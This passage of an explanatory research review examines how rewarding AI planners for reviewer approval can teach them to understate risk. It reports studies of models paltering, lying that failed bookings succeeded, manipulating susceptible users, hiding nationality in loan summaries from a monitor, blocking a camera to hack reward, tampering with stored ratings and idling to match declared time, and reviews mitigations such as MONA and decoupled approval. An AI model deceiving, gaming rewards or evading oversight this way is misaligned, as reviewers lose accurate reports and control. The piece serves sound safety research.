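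A developer could run the equivalent test on a planner by asking for the outage risk outside the approval process and comparing the answer with the declared figure. If the planner answered 8% there but declared 2% to the reviewer, the developer would have evidence that approval affected the risk the planner reported more than the risk it estimated.

### True statements that mislead

An assistant can also mislead a customer with literally true statements, which *Machine Bullshit* calls paltering. In the shop, paltering increased by 57.8% after training on immediate feedback, and claims made without evidence increased by 55.6%.

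One customer needed a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter, which traps fine particles. Before training, Llama-3-8B named the two models that had one and recommended the cheaper, at $302. After training, it recommended a $268 model as the cheapest that "may meet your requirement". It praised the fact that the cleaner was corded and bagless, but left out that the table didn't specify the filter. (It also called the cleaner popular with customers, for which the table gave no support.)

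A planner could do the same by writing that the last three migrations finished without an outage, while leaving out that those databases were a tenth of the size. Paltering is probably the most likely way for a planner to understate risk, because a reviewer who checked each sentence would find nothing false. Inventing a 2% figure is riskier for the planner because someone might ask where it came from, so an approval reward gives it a reason to palter instead.

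The researchers also used a regression to estimate how much the presence of each kind of misleading language (paltering, unsupported claims, vague wording and empty rhetoric) lowered a customer's utility. Paltering was associated with a utility 0.49 lower before training and 0.89 lower after. The estimate for unsupported claims hardly changed, from −0.58 to −0.53.

These estimates are less reliable than the figures for false claims. People who labelled a sample of responses from a related test set agreed only slightly on what counted as paltering, and the AI judge whose labels the estimates rely on matched the human majority 70% of the time. The regression also can't establish that paltering caused the lower utility. If the trained assistant paltered mainly when the cheapest product was unsuitable, utility would be lower in those cases partly because the scenarios were harder.

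### Training on a thumbs up or thumbs down

Users often give approval with a click. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In each round, they collected conversations with the current model, then trained it towards those with the best feedback and away from those with the worst.

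In a booking task, a user asks an assistant to book something like a flight or a restaurant table. The booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Simulated users tended to give negative feedback when the assistant mentioned the error, and after training the assistant often claimed that the booking had succeeded. In other conversations it questioned whether the trip was a good idea, or carried on as if it had never tried to book.

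The starting model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had already gone through safety training and rarely behaved badly in most of the tasks, but the harmful behaviour still appeared within a few rounds. This supports the premise that training can find misleading descriptions even when they are rare at the start.

Williams and colleagues also tested whether the problem arises only when many users are gullible. They used a different task, in which users asked for therapy-like advice and some rewarded the assistant for encouraging harmful behaviour. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to identify them from background information and treated the others appropriately. This information made the susceptible users fairly easy to identify, but in later tests with 50% susceptible users, subtler differences could be enough for the model to tell users apart.

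A planner that can see reviewers' past decisions might learn to report the full 8% to careful reviewers and a lower figure to trusting ones. Testing it only with careful reviewers would not reveal the understatement.

The researchers tried two main ways of preventing the harmful behaviour:

- They mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up as much as 75% of the data, the harmful behaviour fell little. In the therapy task the model nevertheless did better on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, so it looked safer than it was.
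- They had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked best everywhere. In the booking task, it stopped the assistant from learning to lie about completed bookings, and the assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead.

The booking result suggests that filtering out false risk figures may not stop a planner from misleading its reviewer. A planner that could no longer declare "2%" might steer the reviewer away from asking about outages, for example by filling the description with details of the backup procedure.

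Williams and colleagues found similar increases in harmful behaviour with Gemma-2 models, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters. When they had a trained model write out its reasoning before answering, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. They warn that such reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer, so it is weak evidence of an intention to manipulate.

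### How far the results carry over to plans

These experiments are much better evidence of how training on biased approval affects a model than of whether approval is biased. Williams and colleagues chose tasks where they expected problems, and their simulated users disliked hearing about errors. They argue that even a small minority of such users would be enough to cause these problems. But the models weren't trained on ratings from real people, and the 200 people who tried the shopping assistants gave both almost the same immediate rating.

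The customers also couldn't check a claim before rating it, either by looking up the television's specifications or by asking another seller, so the detection rate d in the earlier calculation was effectively zero. The head of operations can ask a colleague whether a backup exists and how large the database is, and training with such checks should produce fewer false statements about those facts. Her position is closer to the customers' when she judges the outage risk, because no colleague can look it up.

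The shop assistants came from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, released in 2023 and 2024, so it is hard to predict from them what current models would do. A more capable planner might have stronger habits of honesty from the rest of its training, but it would also be better at writing persuasive descriptions and guessing what reviewers want to read. The Gemma results suggest that somewhat larger models aren't automatically protected, but they don't show which effect would be stronger in a much larger one.

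Product features are also simpler than plans. A television either has 8K resolution or doesn't, whereas a migration plan combines dozens of facts with estimates about the future. Paltering should be easier in a plan because the planner has more to select from.

### Why hindsight led to accurate advice

The shopping assistants trained with hindsight generally gave more accurate advice, even though the earlier arithmetic showed that a planner rewarded for results can still gain by omitting a risk, because the omission gets more plans approved. Several features of the shop help explain this result.

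The feedback covered whatever the customer did, including buying a different product or nothing, and the assistant did not need to sell any particular television. It was therefore like the planner described earlier that also receives the value of whatever the company does after rejecting its plan.

Customers could also check the assistant's claims directly against the outcome. A customer who was falsely told that a television had 8K resolution would discover the error on delivery and could recall the assistant's claim. The rating form listed misleading or incorrect information as a reason for the lowest score. Ratings given in hindsight therefore rewarded accurate description as well as a good purchase, at least for the feature the customer cared about.

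An assistant trained with hindsight could still make false claims that the outcome didn't test. In a case that Liang and colleagues present as a failure, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers were suitable, one at $950 and one at $770. The hindsight-trained assistant told the customer that only the $950 one was suitable, and the customer bought it. With partial hindsight, the customer learns that the racks are adjustable but not that a cheaper dishwasher had them too. A planner trained this way might describe its chosen plan accurately and still exaggerate the cost of the alternatives.

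Risk creates a harder problem because a single outcome is weak evidence of a probability. Suppose a hindsight reviewer gives 1 to an approved migration that goes well, 0 to a rejected plan, and −1 to an outage that the description warned about. If the planner states the 8% risk and has a 50% chance of approval, it scores 0.42 on average. If it omits the risk, its plan is approved 90% of the time, and 92% of those migrations go well. Omitting the risk gives a higher average score unless the reviewer rates an outage without warning at about −5.7 or lower.

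Unlike real outcomes, simulation offers a way around this problem. The developer could show the reviewer a hundred simulated Saturdays for the same plan. About eight would include an outage, and she could compare that number with the declared 2%. This would work only if the simulator used a sound estimate of the risk, which is harder to supply than a television's resolution.

The simulation must also run long enough for the harm to appear. Liang and colleagues prove that if later consequences count for less, the error from stopping early shrinks as the rater sees more of the future. If each day counts 10% less than the day before, consequences beyond the first week could account for up to 43% of the maximum possible total, and those beyond the first month for less than 4%. A reviewer who saw only a quiet Saturday night would miss corrupted records that were discovered two weeks later.

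In one of Williams and colleagues' tasks, a simulated transplant patient asked whether to skip a dose of the medication that prevents organ rejection, and the trained assistant encouraged it. The patient skipped the dose and reported feeling wonderful. The training rewarded advice like this because the later feedback came after the patient had acted on it but before the harm appeared.

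## What current models and products show

Many of the agents that companies now sell give forecasts that are too optimistic, though not for every kind of cost. That fits the idea that approval rewards are already teaching planners to understate risk and cost. But an agent may also give a low figure because it can't accurately estimate how hard the task is, or because it imitates how people write about their plans. Comparing forecasts with results shows the size and direction of the error, but not its cause.

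### Forecasts of success

The closest measured equivalent of the outage risk is an agent's forecast of whether it will fail. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested such forecasts on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark in which agents change real software projects and automatic tests check whether the changes work. For each task, another copy of the same model estimated the chance of success. It made one estimate before the work started, when it could read the task and the code but couldn't run anything, and another after seeing the finished change.

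Turned into risks of failure, the average forecasts were:

| Model | Tasks that failed | Forecast before the work | Forecast after seeing the work | Forecast when told to look for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 65% | 30% | 27% | 39% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78% | 1% | 23% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 36% | 39% | 53% |

Anyone who relied on GPT-5.2-Codex's advance forecasts would have expected 30 failures and seen 65. The forecasts also ranked tasks poorly. Given one task it would complete and one it would fail, the model rated the first as safer 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

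The last column shows how much a declared risk depends on how someone asks for it. Telling the copy to look for bugs raised its forecast of failure by 12 to 15 points. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the rise was about the same for changes that worked and changes that didn't, so the instruction raised the model's forecasts without helping it tell the two apart.

Forecasts can also be too pessimistic. When a copy of Opus 4.5 judged work in progress, its average estimate of the chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, below the true rate of 27%. The estimate fell by similar amounts whether or not the work eventually succeeded.

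Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that every Llama, GPT and Claude model they tested overestimated its success on 1,140 short programming tasks. Newer Claude models overestimated less, but there was no such trend among the Llama or GPT models. On longer tasks, all ten models tested were overconfident, and the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked.

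Newer models have replaced all of these. A model that completes 95% of its tasks can overestimate its success rate by at most five percentage points, so optimism should matter most on tasks near the limit of what a model can do.

### Forecasts of cost and time

Agents usually underestimate how much text they will process. Developers charge for this text by the token, a unit somewhat shorter than a word. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) had eight models forecast their token use on 500 software tasks after letting each one inspect the code. All eight tended to guess too low, and the correlation between forecast and actual use was at most 0.39.

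The errors were worst for input tokens, the text that a model reads. An agent typically rereads the whole history of its work at every step, which is easy to overlook. Suppose it starts with 10,000 tokens of material, takes 50 steps, and adds 2,000 tokens after each one. By the last step, the history is 108,000 tokens long, but the agent has read 2.95 million tokens in total, about 27 times as many. A planner that counted each piece of text only once would greatly understate its cost, even with no incentive to do so. Bai and colleagues didn't test whether their models made this mistake.

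Token use is also hard for anyone to predict. On the same task, the most expensive of four runs typically used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest. *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.4's advance forecasts with those of a statistical predictor trained on records of earlier runs. On software tasks, GPT-5.4 was off by 152,000 tokens on average and the predictor by 144,000, only 5% less. This suggests that much of the error comes from the difficulty of the problem. The averages include both overestimates and underestimates, so they aren't evidence of understatement.

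GPT-5.4 also gave ranges that were too narrow. At the start of tasks that the researchers ran repeatedly, its 90% ranges contained the actual figure only 52.7% of the time. A planner that estimates "ten to fourteen hours" for work that could take six to thirty misinforms the reviewer even if its middle estimate is right.

In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked five models, after every step of a task, to give a range for the resources they still needed or declare the task impossible. The tasks were a box-pushing puzzle, questions that required searching, software repairs, and a simulated warehouse with limits on money, time and storage space. In all 20 combinations of model and task type, underestimates were more common than overestimates.

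The models were also slow to predict failure. In runs that eventually failed, their predictions that the task was still feasible stayed above 70% even after they had used 60% of the budget. Even so, stopping a run whenever the model predicted that the task was impossible would have saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens used in failed runs, and lowered the success rate by only 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

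Forecasts of time err the other way. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, asked three recent models how many minutes they would need for each of 222 tasks, then timed them in separate runs without a deadline:

| Model | Median forecast | Median actual time | Forecasts that were too high | Average ratio of forecast to actual time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 min | 6 min | 83% | about 3 |
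| GPT-6 Astra | 15 min | 10 min | 66% | 1.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 15 min | 13 min | 63% | 1.3 |

*Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) reports even larger overestimates, of four to seven times, with models often predicting minutes for tasks that took them seconds. Imitation of human writing is a plausible cause, since most of what people have written about how long work takes is about people, but it probably isn't the only one. In a preliminary study by Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol gave estimates three to four times longer for a skilled professional than for themselves, so they made some allowance for their own speed.

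A planner that had learned to make its plans look less demanding should understate time as well as tokens. The overestimates of time are therefore weak evidence against the idea that approval rewards explain all of these errors. The evidence is weak because the studies of tokens and time used different models, and nobody was going to approve or reject a plan based on the forecasts. None of the studies tested estimates of the hours an engineer would have to work, which is the figure in the migration plan.

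Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also found a problem with checking declared time against logged time. When they told agents to work for a set period, GPT-6 Astra finished within 5% of it in 63% of runs. The researchers read the records of 49 of these punctual runs on computer-use tasks. In 11, the agent was still doing productive work near the end. In 24, it was rechecking what it had already done, and in 14 it appeared to finish and then slept until the time was up. The agents had been told to fill the period, so they were partly following instructions when they waited. But a planner rewarded for matching its declared hours could also learn to declare more time than it needs and idle for the rest.

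### Separating reward from ignorance

One experiment by Barkan and colleagues gives some support to the view that the models sincerely overrate themselves. The researchers offered each model nine contracts in a row for programming tasks, paying $1 for a success and charging $1 for a failure. They chose the tasks so that the model could complete about half. For each contract, the model estimated its chance of success and then accepted or declined.

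The models' decisions fitted their stated estimates. They lost money by taking on too much work because those estimates were too high. A model whose stated estimates were higher than its actual ones should have declined more contracts than the stated estimates implied. Several models became more selective after failures, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of the contracts by the fifth, although its stated estimates fell much less. The researchers attributed this gap to risk aversion, but it could also mean that the stated estimates left out part of what the model had learned. A model that has just written "80%" may also accept the contract simply to be consistent, which weakens the test.

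Lin and colleagues' training results suggest that some optimism doesn't come from a lack of ability. Before training, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, judged whether a task was still feasible with 25.5% accuracy. After it was trained to imitate correct judgements, it reached about 90%, which the researchers took as a sign that it already had the ability. Its ranges for the remaining cost improved much less, and even after reinforcement learning they contained the true figure at most 47% of the time. A developer might therefore find it easier to get an honest "this will probably fail" from a planner than a reliable number of hours. But the results don't show why the model hadn't used this ability before, and nothing in them points to approval as the cause.

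The cause would be clearer if a developer compared the planner's private estimate with its declared one, both before and after approval training. *Machine Bullshit* did this for product claims. None of the forecasting studies above compares the two estimates or tests a model before and after approval training.

Suppose the real outage risk is 8%:

- If the planner gives 2% both privately and in its description before any approval training, reviewers' approval in that training can't be the cause.
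- If it gives 8% in both places before training, and afterwards gives 8% privately but 2% to the reviewer, training has changed what it reports.
- If it gives 2% in both places after training, the reward may have changed the estimate itself, and a private question alone would make this look like ignorance.

Any further training can shift a model's forecasts, so the developer would also need a control. It could train another copy on the same plans with the reviewers' verdicts shuffled at random. If that copy's forecasts also drifted towards 2%, the reviewers' verdicts would not be the cause.

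Outsiders can't easily run this test on commercial models, because it requires a copy of the model from before the approval training. Even the developer may lack a clean starting point if earlier training on human ratings has already shaped how the model describes risk. A model might also answer a "private" question as if somebody will grade the answer.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In at least one case, a developer linked users' approval to a change in a deployed product. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

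OpenAI said on 29 April that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. In a more specific account on 2 May, it said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and the update's other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also noted that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers.

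OpenAI released the model after its standard evaluations and trials with a small share of users looked good, although some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. None of the evaluations that OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy.

This is good evidence that training for approval can make a large commercial model less accurate, and that ordinary safety training doesn't always prevent it. It also bears on the premise that nothing else in the reward offsets the gain from a misleading answer. By OpenAI's account, other parts of the reward did offset that gain until the company changed the balance. A planner could therefore report risks accurately for several versions and then start to understate them after a developer gave more weight to user ratings, even if reviewers' habits had stayed the same.

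But the episode concerned flattery, and users were rating conversations, not plans with a declared risk and cost. A model can praise a migration plan extravagantly and still state the 8%. OpenAI also changed several things at once, so its accounts don't show how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed.

### Training on accepted code

In a September 2025 post, Cursor, which makes a code editor, described training its Tab model on whether users accept its suggestions. Tab suggests the next edit while a programmer types. Cursor illustrated the method with a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing.

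If p is the chance that the programmer accepts, showing a suggestion earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model gains by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor reported that the new model made 21% fewer suggestions and that its acceptance rate was 28% higher.

Training on acceptance made this model more restrained, because it could stay silent and receive a reward of 0 instead of a penalty. A planner that must always submit something can't stay silent, but it could tell the head of operations that it has no plan worth approving, and a developer could give that answer a reward of 0 too.

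The programmer also sees the suggested code. She may miss a bug in it, but no separate description makes the code sound safer than it is. Cursor's post confirms that a company trains on acceptance in a coding tool, which Lambert's textbook had only made plausible. Neither the post nor OpenAI's accounts describe rewarding a model for getting a plan approved.

### What users report

Complaints from users show what goes wrong in practice, though not how often. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, searched 163,487 Reddit posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 for cases where an agent had carried out a task in a way its user didn't expect. With the help of a language model, they found 6,623 such cases and sorted them into 23 categories. These are the ones closest to a planner's description of its work:

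| Failure | Share of reported failures |
|---|---|
| The agent used time or computing power without making progress | 15.4% |
| It departed from the agreed or expected plan | 11.5% |
| It reported actions that it had not taken | 10.3% |
| It used far more resources than the user thought the task needed | 9.1% |
| It expressed more certainty than it had grounds for | 3.6% |

The figures are shares of complaints, so 10.3% doesn't mean agents falsely report a tenth of their work. People also post more readily about failures that are dramatic or annoying. Mittal and colleagues don't establish why the agents behaved as they did. A lost record of what the agent had done could cause a false report of finished work as easily as a reward could.

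Departing from an approved plan undermines the approval even if the plan's figures were accurate. One user complained that an agent had quietly done something other than the plan they approved. If the planner copies the database in a different way on Saturday night, an accurate description gives the head of operations little protection, because the 8% was the risk of the plan she read.

None of the 23 categories covers plans that understate risk or cost, but this doesn't show that such plans are rare. Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users, who rated the more serious failures as harder to notice and had generally encountered the easily noticed ones more often. An understated outage risk must be among the hardest to notice. If the migration goes well, the user has nothing to complain about, and if it fails after the plan declared a 2% risk, the failure looks like bad luck.

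## Training setups: what is approved, when, and how far credit reaches

A developer who suspects that rewarding approval leads a planner to leave out risks can change which text reviewers judge, when they judge it, or which of the planner's actions get credit for the result. In the migration example, reviewers approve the accurate description 50% of the time and the one without the risk 90% of the time. A new setup helps only if it narrows that 0.4 gap in reward or weakens the gap's effect on the planner.

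### Training each step on its own score

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that come after it. Suppose a planner proposes a migration, carries it out and then reports how it went. A high score for the report also reinforces the proposal, so the planner can learn to make proposals that raise its later scores. It might propose monitoring software that ignores outages shorter than two hours, which would make its reports look better.

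Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed a training method that removes this incentive. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", and the method works as follows:

1. The planner takes one action, such as submitting a proposal.
2. An overseer judges how useful the action will be for the rest of the task, without seeing what it leads to.
3. The developer trains that action on the overseer's approval, plus any reward it earns immediately.
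4. The planner takes its next action, which gets its own score. None of that score goes back to the proposal.

In ordinary training, the proposal's reward is

immediate reward + expected rewards from all later steps

and under MONA it is

immediate reward + overseer's approval of the proposal

If the overseer sees no benefit in having the monitoring software ignore short outages, she gives the proposal no extra approval for it, even if she doesn't realise that this would make later reports look better than they should. Those reports can't make up for the missing approval.

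### Three tests against ordinary training

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on three artificial tasks, using the same rewards for both.

In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another copy of the model scored the tests for correctness, with no instruction to consider how much of the problem they covered. The program's score depended mainly on the share of those tests it passed. Across ten runs of each method, ordinary training produced easy tests and poor programs that passed them. Programs from MONA scored lower on the model's own tests but higher on a separate set of good ones. (Flash was already skilled at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer, to leave training something to improve.)

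The second task resembles plan review more closely, because a decision depends on a description. The model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan after reading only the summary. In the made-up data, the correct decision matched the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time and their nationality every time. A correct decision scored 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

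In five runs of each method, MONA reached about 0.4 and ordinary training went higher. A monitor that checked the summaries for nationality found almost nothing with either method. But when the researchers changed only an applicant's nationality, the ordinarily trained model's score fell sharply, while MONA's stayed about the same.

The ordinarily trained model had learned to convey nationality through tone. One Welsh teacher earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113, and her summary highlighted a "very low debt-to-income ratio". The summary for an otherwise identical English teacher contained a warning that she had very little disposable income. A planner could do something similar by stating the 8% outage risk in a sentence that makes it sound trivial.

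The third task, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid on which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the task when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with a box and then earn reward for pushing in both. In a version trained with PPO, agents learned to block the camera in two of three ordinary runs, while with MONA they learned to push in a single box. When training started with an agent that always blocked the camera, MONA removed that behavior.

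### A misleading description needs only one step

Leaving out the outage risk wins approval in the same step that the reviewer reads the description. No later reward is involved, so MONA does not change the gap of 0.4.

Farquhar and colleagues use "single-step reward hacking" to mean an undesired action that earns a high reward by itself, such as flattery. They leave this problem to methods other than MONA, such as better tools for overseers. They prove that MONA removes the incentive to influence later steps, but point out that the agent can still gain by making a human rater expect good results. They also warn that letting the agent explain its action before the overseer scores it can make single-step hacking more likely, and a plan description is such an explanation.

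David Lindner, one of the paper's co-authors, said in an interview with Daniel Filan that RLHF is in a sense already a form of MONA, because developers typically train on a single response. A planner that submits one plan and receives one rating is also trained on a single response, so switching to MONA would change very little.

The programming result also depended on which tests happened to score well in the first step. Filan asked why MONA didn't produce trivial tests, since a trivial test can be correct. Lindner thought that the model scoring the tests probably gave thorough ones higher scores, even though its instructions mentioned only correctness. The team had not tried rewarding correctness alone. So once MONA had cut the link to later rewards, the remaining score probably still gave a slight incentive to write good tests. In the migration example, the score rewards leaving out the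 risk, because reviewers prefer the description without it.

MONA can even remove a useful restraint. Rewarding results discourages a planner from overselling migrations that are bad on average. Under MONA, a migration's result doesn't affect the reward for describing it, so the planner can again earn more reward by leaving out the risk. The overseer would have to discourage this herself, but she may know about the risk only from the planner.

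Farquhar and colleagues advise against letting outcomes back into the approval, as happens in hindsight feedback. When they scored each summary in the loan task by the decision a fixed copy of the model made after reading it, the summaries again conveyed nationality, this time through their sentiment. A developer therefore has to decide which problem is more pressing. Misleading descriptions are probably the bigger problem for a planner that writes one description and waits for a verdict. Problems spread over many steps may matter more if an agent works for days and can influence how people evaluate it.

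Filan also raised the possibility that an overseer who looks ahead might correctly foresee that an action will lead to a good-looking result, but not that it will do so by bad means. For example, the planner might hand the switchover to a complicated script, and the head of operations might be able to tell only that the script will report success. Her approval would then reward whatever the script does to report it. Lindner agreed that this could happen, but expected that overseers would more often either fail to foresee the good-looking result or see what was wrong with it.

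Judging smaller steps might help. Farquhar and colleagues recommend steps no larger than evaluators can judge accurately. The head of operations could approve the backup, the trial run and the switchover separately, and she would probably judge a backup more accurately than a whole migration. The outage risk is harder to split up, because it depends on how the parts work together.

MONA also makes a planner somewhat less useful, since it won't learn good strategies whose value the overseer can't see. The researchers don't recommend it for today's systems, where they think the risks are still limited.

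### Approval from an imperfect source

In the camera task, the overseer's approval came from a computed ideal strategy, which no real reviewer has. For the independent preprint *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) built software to compare this "oracle" approval with noisy, deliberately misspecified and learned versions.

Heath's learned version used two simple classifiers trained on sample runs. One estimated the probability that a move would lead to the intended behaviour, and the other estimated the probability that it would lead to hacking. The approval was the first probability minus the second.

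| Training | Runs with hacking | Runs with the intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with oracle approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data the MONA team released, so they confirm the original result without repeating the training. The third row is new, but it is weak evidence of safety because the agent rarely did what it was supposed to and so had little opportunity to cheat. It also trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most of Heath's settings had a single run. Longer training might have produced a competent agent or one that learned to block the camera.

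The preprint gives no separate figures for noisy and misspecified approval. Farquhar and colleagues had already tested noise, and found that an agent with very noisy approval blocked the camera more often than one with no approval. But the agent without approval had to look further ahead to learn the task.

Reviewers who dislike declared risks would bias a planner's approval signal in the same direction every time, unlike random noise. Heath's learned approval could in principle penalise omissions, but someone would first have to collect plan descriptions and label the ones that leave out a risk.

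### Asking about an action that the agent did not take

A planner might also tamper with the approval after the reviewer has given it. A planner with access to the company's servers could edit the table that stores the ratings. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a training method designed to address this kind of tampering.

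At each step, the method draws two actions independently from the agent's current policy. The agent carries out one, and the supervisor rates the other. Training uses the rating only to make the rated action more or less likely. The executed action may still corrupt the rating, but the rating is of the other action.

Suppose a planner spends half its time on ordinary work, which a supervisor rates at 1, and half on editing the ratings table, which she rates at 0. Each edit adds 10 to the next rating in the table. In ordinary training, editing scores 10 and work scores 1, so the planner learns to edit. With decoupled approval, the planner executes an edit half the time, whichever action the supervisor is rating. Both ratings therefore rise by 5 on average, to 6 for work and 5 for editing, so work still leads by 1.

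Uesato and colleagues proved that this holds on average whenever tampering adds the same amount to every rating. They tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collected apples. The distance between two blocks stored the agent's feedback, so the agent could change it by pushing the blocks.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
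| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards that the agent couldn't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row had nothing to gain by moving the blocks, so its 6% presumably reflects accidental contact. Most of the reduction in tampering came with approval training that, like MONA, gives a step no credit for later rewards. Decoupling accounted for the rest. With a second learning algorithm, decoupling reduced tampering from 26% to 12%. A network trained on the true rewards gave the approval, so the approval was accurate by design and involved no human ratings.

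Decoupling does not stop persuasive wording from raising a plan's rating, because the wording is part of the plan that the reviewer rates. Edits to the ratings table would raise the scores of the accurate and the misleading description equally and leave the gap between them at 0.4. The proof assumes that the supervisor's own judgement is accurate, and a misleading description makes that judgement inaccurate. Uesato and colleagues also describe tampering in which an action raises the rating only for questions about that same action, which breaks their other assumption.

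Decoupling adds little when the head of operations approves a plan before it runs, because the migration can't change a verdict she has already given. Uesato and colleagues explain the idea behind their method with a similar setup, in which a supervisor rates each proposal in advance. Decoupling matters more when people rate plans later, or when the planner can reach the system that stores their ratings.

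It can also make a description harder to check. If the company never carries out the rated plan, the timesheets will record the hours for a different one. The researchers mention the related problem that the supervisor must imagine the consequences of actions she never sees.

### Using approval only as a gate

The simplest way to stop rewarding approval is to train the planner on something else, such as how its plans perform in a test environment. The head of operations still decides which migrations run, but the developer doesn't use those decisions in training.

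This should remove the 0.4 advantage if the developer runs every training plan, whether or not a reviewer would approve it. Otherwise, a plan still needs approval to earn any reward. MONA could block this route if the description were scored separately, for example on accuracy.

The loan experiment tested part of this. The monitor scored the summary, and MONA kept the reward for the decision from reaching it. The nationality signal appeared under ordinary training but not under MONA. But the same model wrote the summary and made the decision, and it had only one fact to hide. Lindner told Filan that stronger training might bring the signal back even under MONA. The experiment supports the idea that separating a description from the decision makes it more neutral, but it doesn't measure how much an approval gate would help.

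Even without training on approvals, an approval gate raises the share of plans that understate risk, because reviewers approve those plans more often. If the planner leaves out the risk in 20% of its descriptions, 31% of the approved ones will lack it, though the planner's own rate stays at 20%.

Uesato and colleagues similarly suggest using a tampering detector to decide whether to deploy a system, rather than to shape its reward. This works best if the developer doesn't keep retraining until some version passes, because repeated attempts would select for versions whose tampering the detector misses.

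If the planner never trains on reviewers' decisions, the developer loses the benefit of what they know. For example, the head of operations may reject every plan for the last Saturday of the month because payroll runs that night. The planner will keep proposing that Saturday unless someone adds the rule by hand.

### A second model that writes the description

A developer who wants to keep training the planner on approvals could have it write only the steps of each plan. A second model, the describer, would read those steps and the server records, then write the description for the reviewer. The developer would reward the describer for accuracy, such as stating hours close to those logged, and never for approval.

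The describer would then have no reason to report an 8% risk as 2%, but the planner would still have a reason to choose plans whose risks the describer would miss. Suppose two versions of the migration carry the same 8% risk, but in one the risk comes from an old billing program that the describer doesn't know to check. The describer would report less risk for that version, so it would be approved more often. Training on approval would favour it as strongly as it favoured omissions before, even though neither model had written anything it had reason to think was false.

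Farquhar and colleagues' experiment with a fixed decision-maker shows that this worry is realistic. Training never changed the model that read the summaries, but the model that wrote them learned to steer it. A describer that relied on the planner's notes could be just as easy to steer. The describer would be safer if it inspected the servers itself, or if the developer also stopped rewarding the planner for approval.

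Farquhar and colleagues, Uesato and colleagues, and Heath did not test a separate describer. The design has two likely drawbacks. A describer that works only from the steps and the records can't report a problem that the planner noticed but didn't write down. It also needs correct answers to train on, which are much easier to get for hours than for outage risk.

### Replacing old judgements

A reward model fitted only once keeps giving a description the same score after reviewers have learned to distrust that description. The developer can update the model by having people rate the planner's current descriptions and then refitting it.

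Whether this helps depends on what the reviewers have learned since the last round. If nobody has told them about any outages, they will still prefer the description that omits the risk. If they always know how common omissions have become, the omission rate settles at about 79% instead of 93%, as in the earlier calculation. It would fall much further if they could also identify individual omissions. It would therefore probably help most to show the reviewers a record of how earlier migrations went.

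Refreshing is a form of what Farquhar and colleagues call patching, where a developer notices bad behaviour and corrects the reward. They consider patching reasonable for current systems, but it requires someone to notice the problem, which is unlikely when a plan understates the outage risk and the migration goes well.

New ratings also let approval change as the agent does, a benefit Uesato and colleagues touch on. Approval should ideally change this way because how good an action is depends on what the agent will do next. Suppose a reviewer rated a risky switchover highly when the planner was good at reversing failed migrations. If a later version is worse at reversing them, the old rating is too generous, even though the description of the switchover hasn't changed.

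The approval signals in the MONA and decoupled-approval experiments stayed fixed during training, so the experiments don't show how often a developer would need to refresh those signals. Each refresh also takes reviewers' time. Lindner called collecting approval expensive and agreed with Filan's suggestion that it probably costs more than MONA's simpler training saves.

### Training lightly or heavily

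A developer can also keep the reward unchanged and train the planner less. In the earlier calculation, light training (β = 0.5) led to omissions in 36% of descriptions, compared with 93% under heavy training (β = 0.1).

Light training also limits the spread of good habits. Suppose that including a tested backup also raises approval by 0.4, that 20% of plans include one before training, and that the two effects add together. After light training, only 36% of plans would include a tested backup, too.

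The choice looks better when reviewers care more about the backup than about the declared risk. If leaving out the risk gained only 0.1, the results would be:

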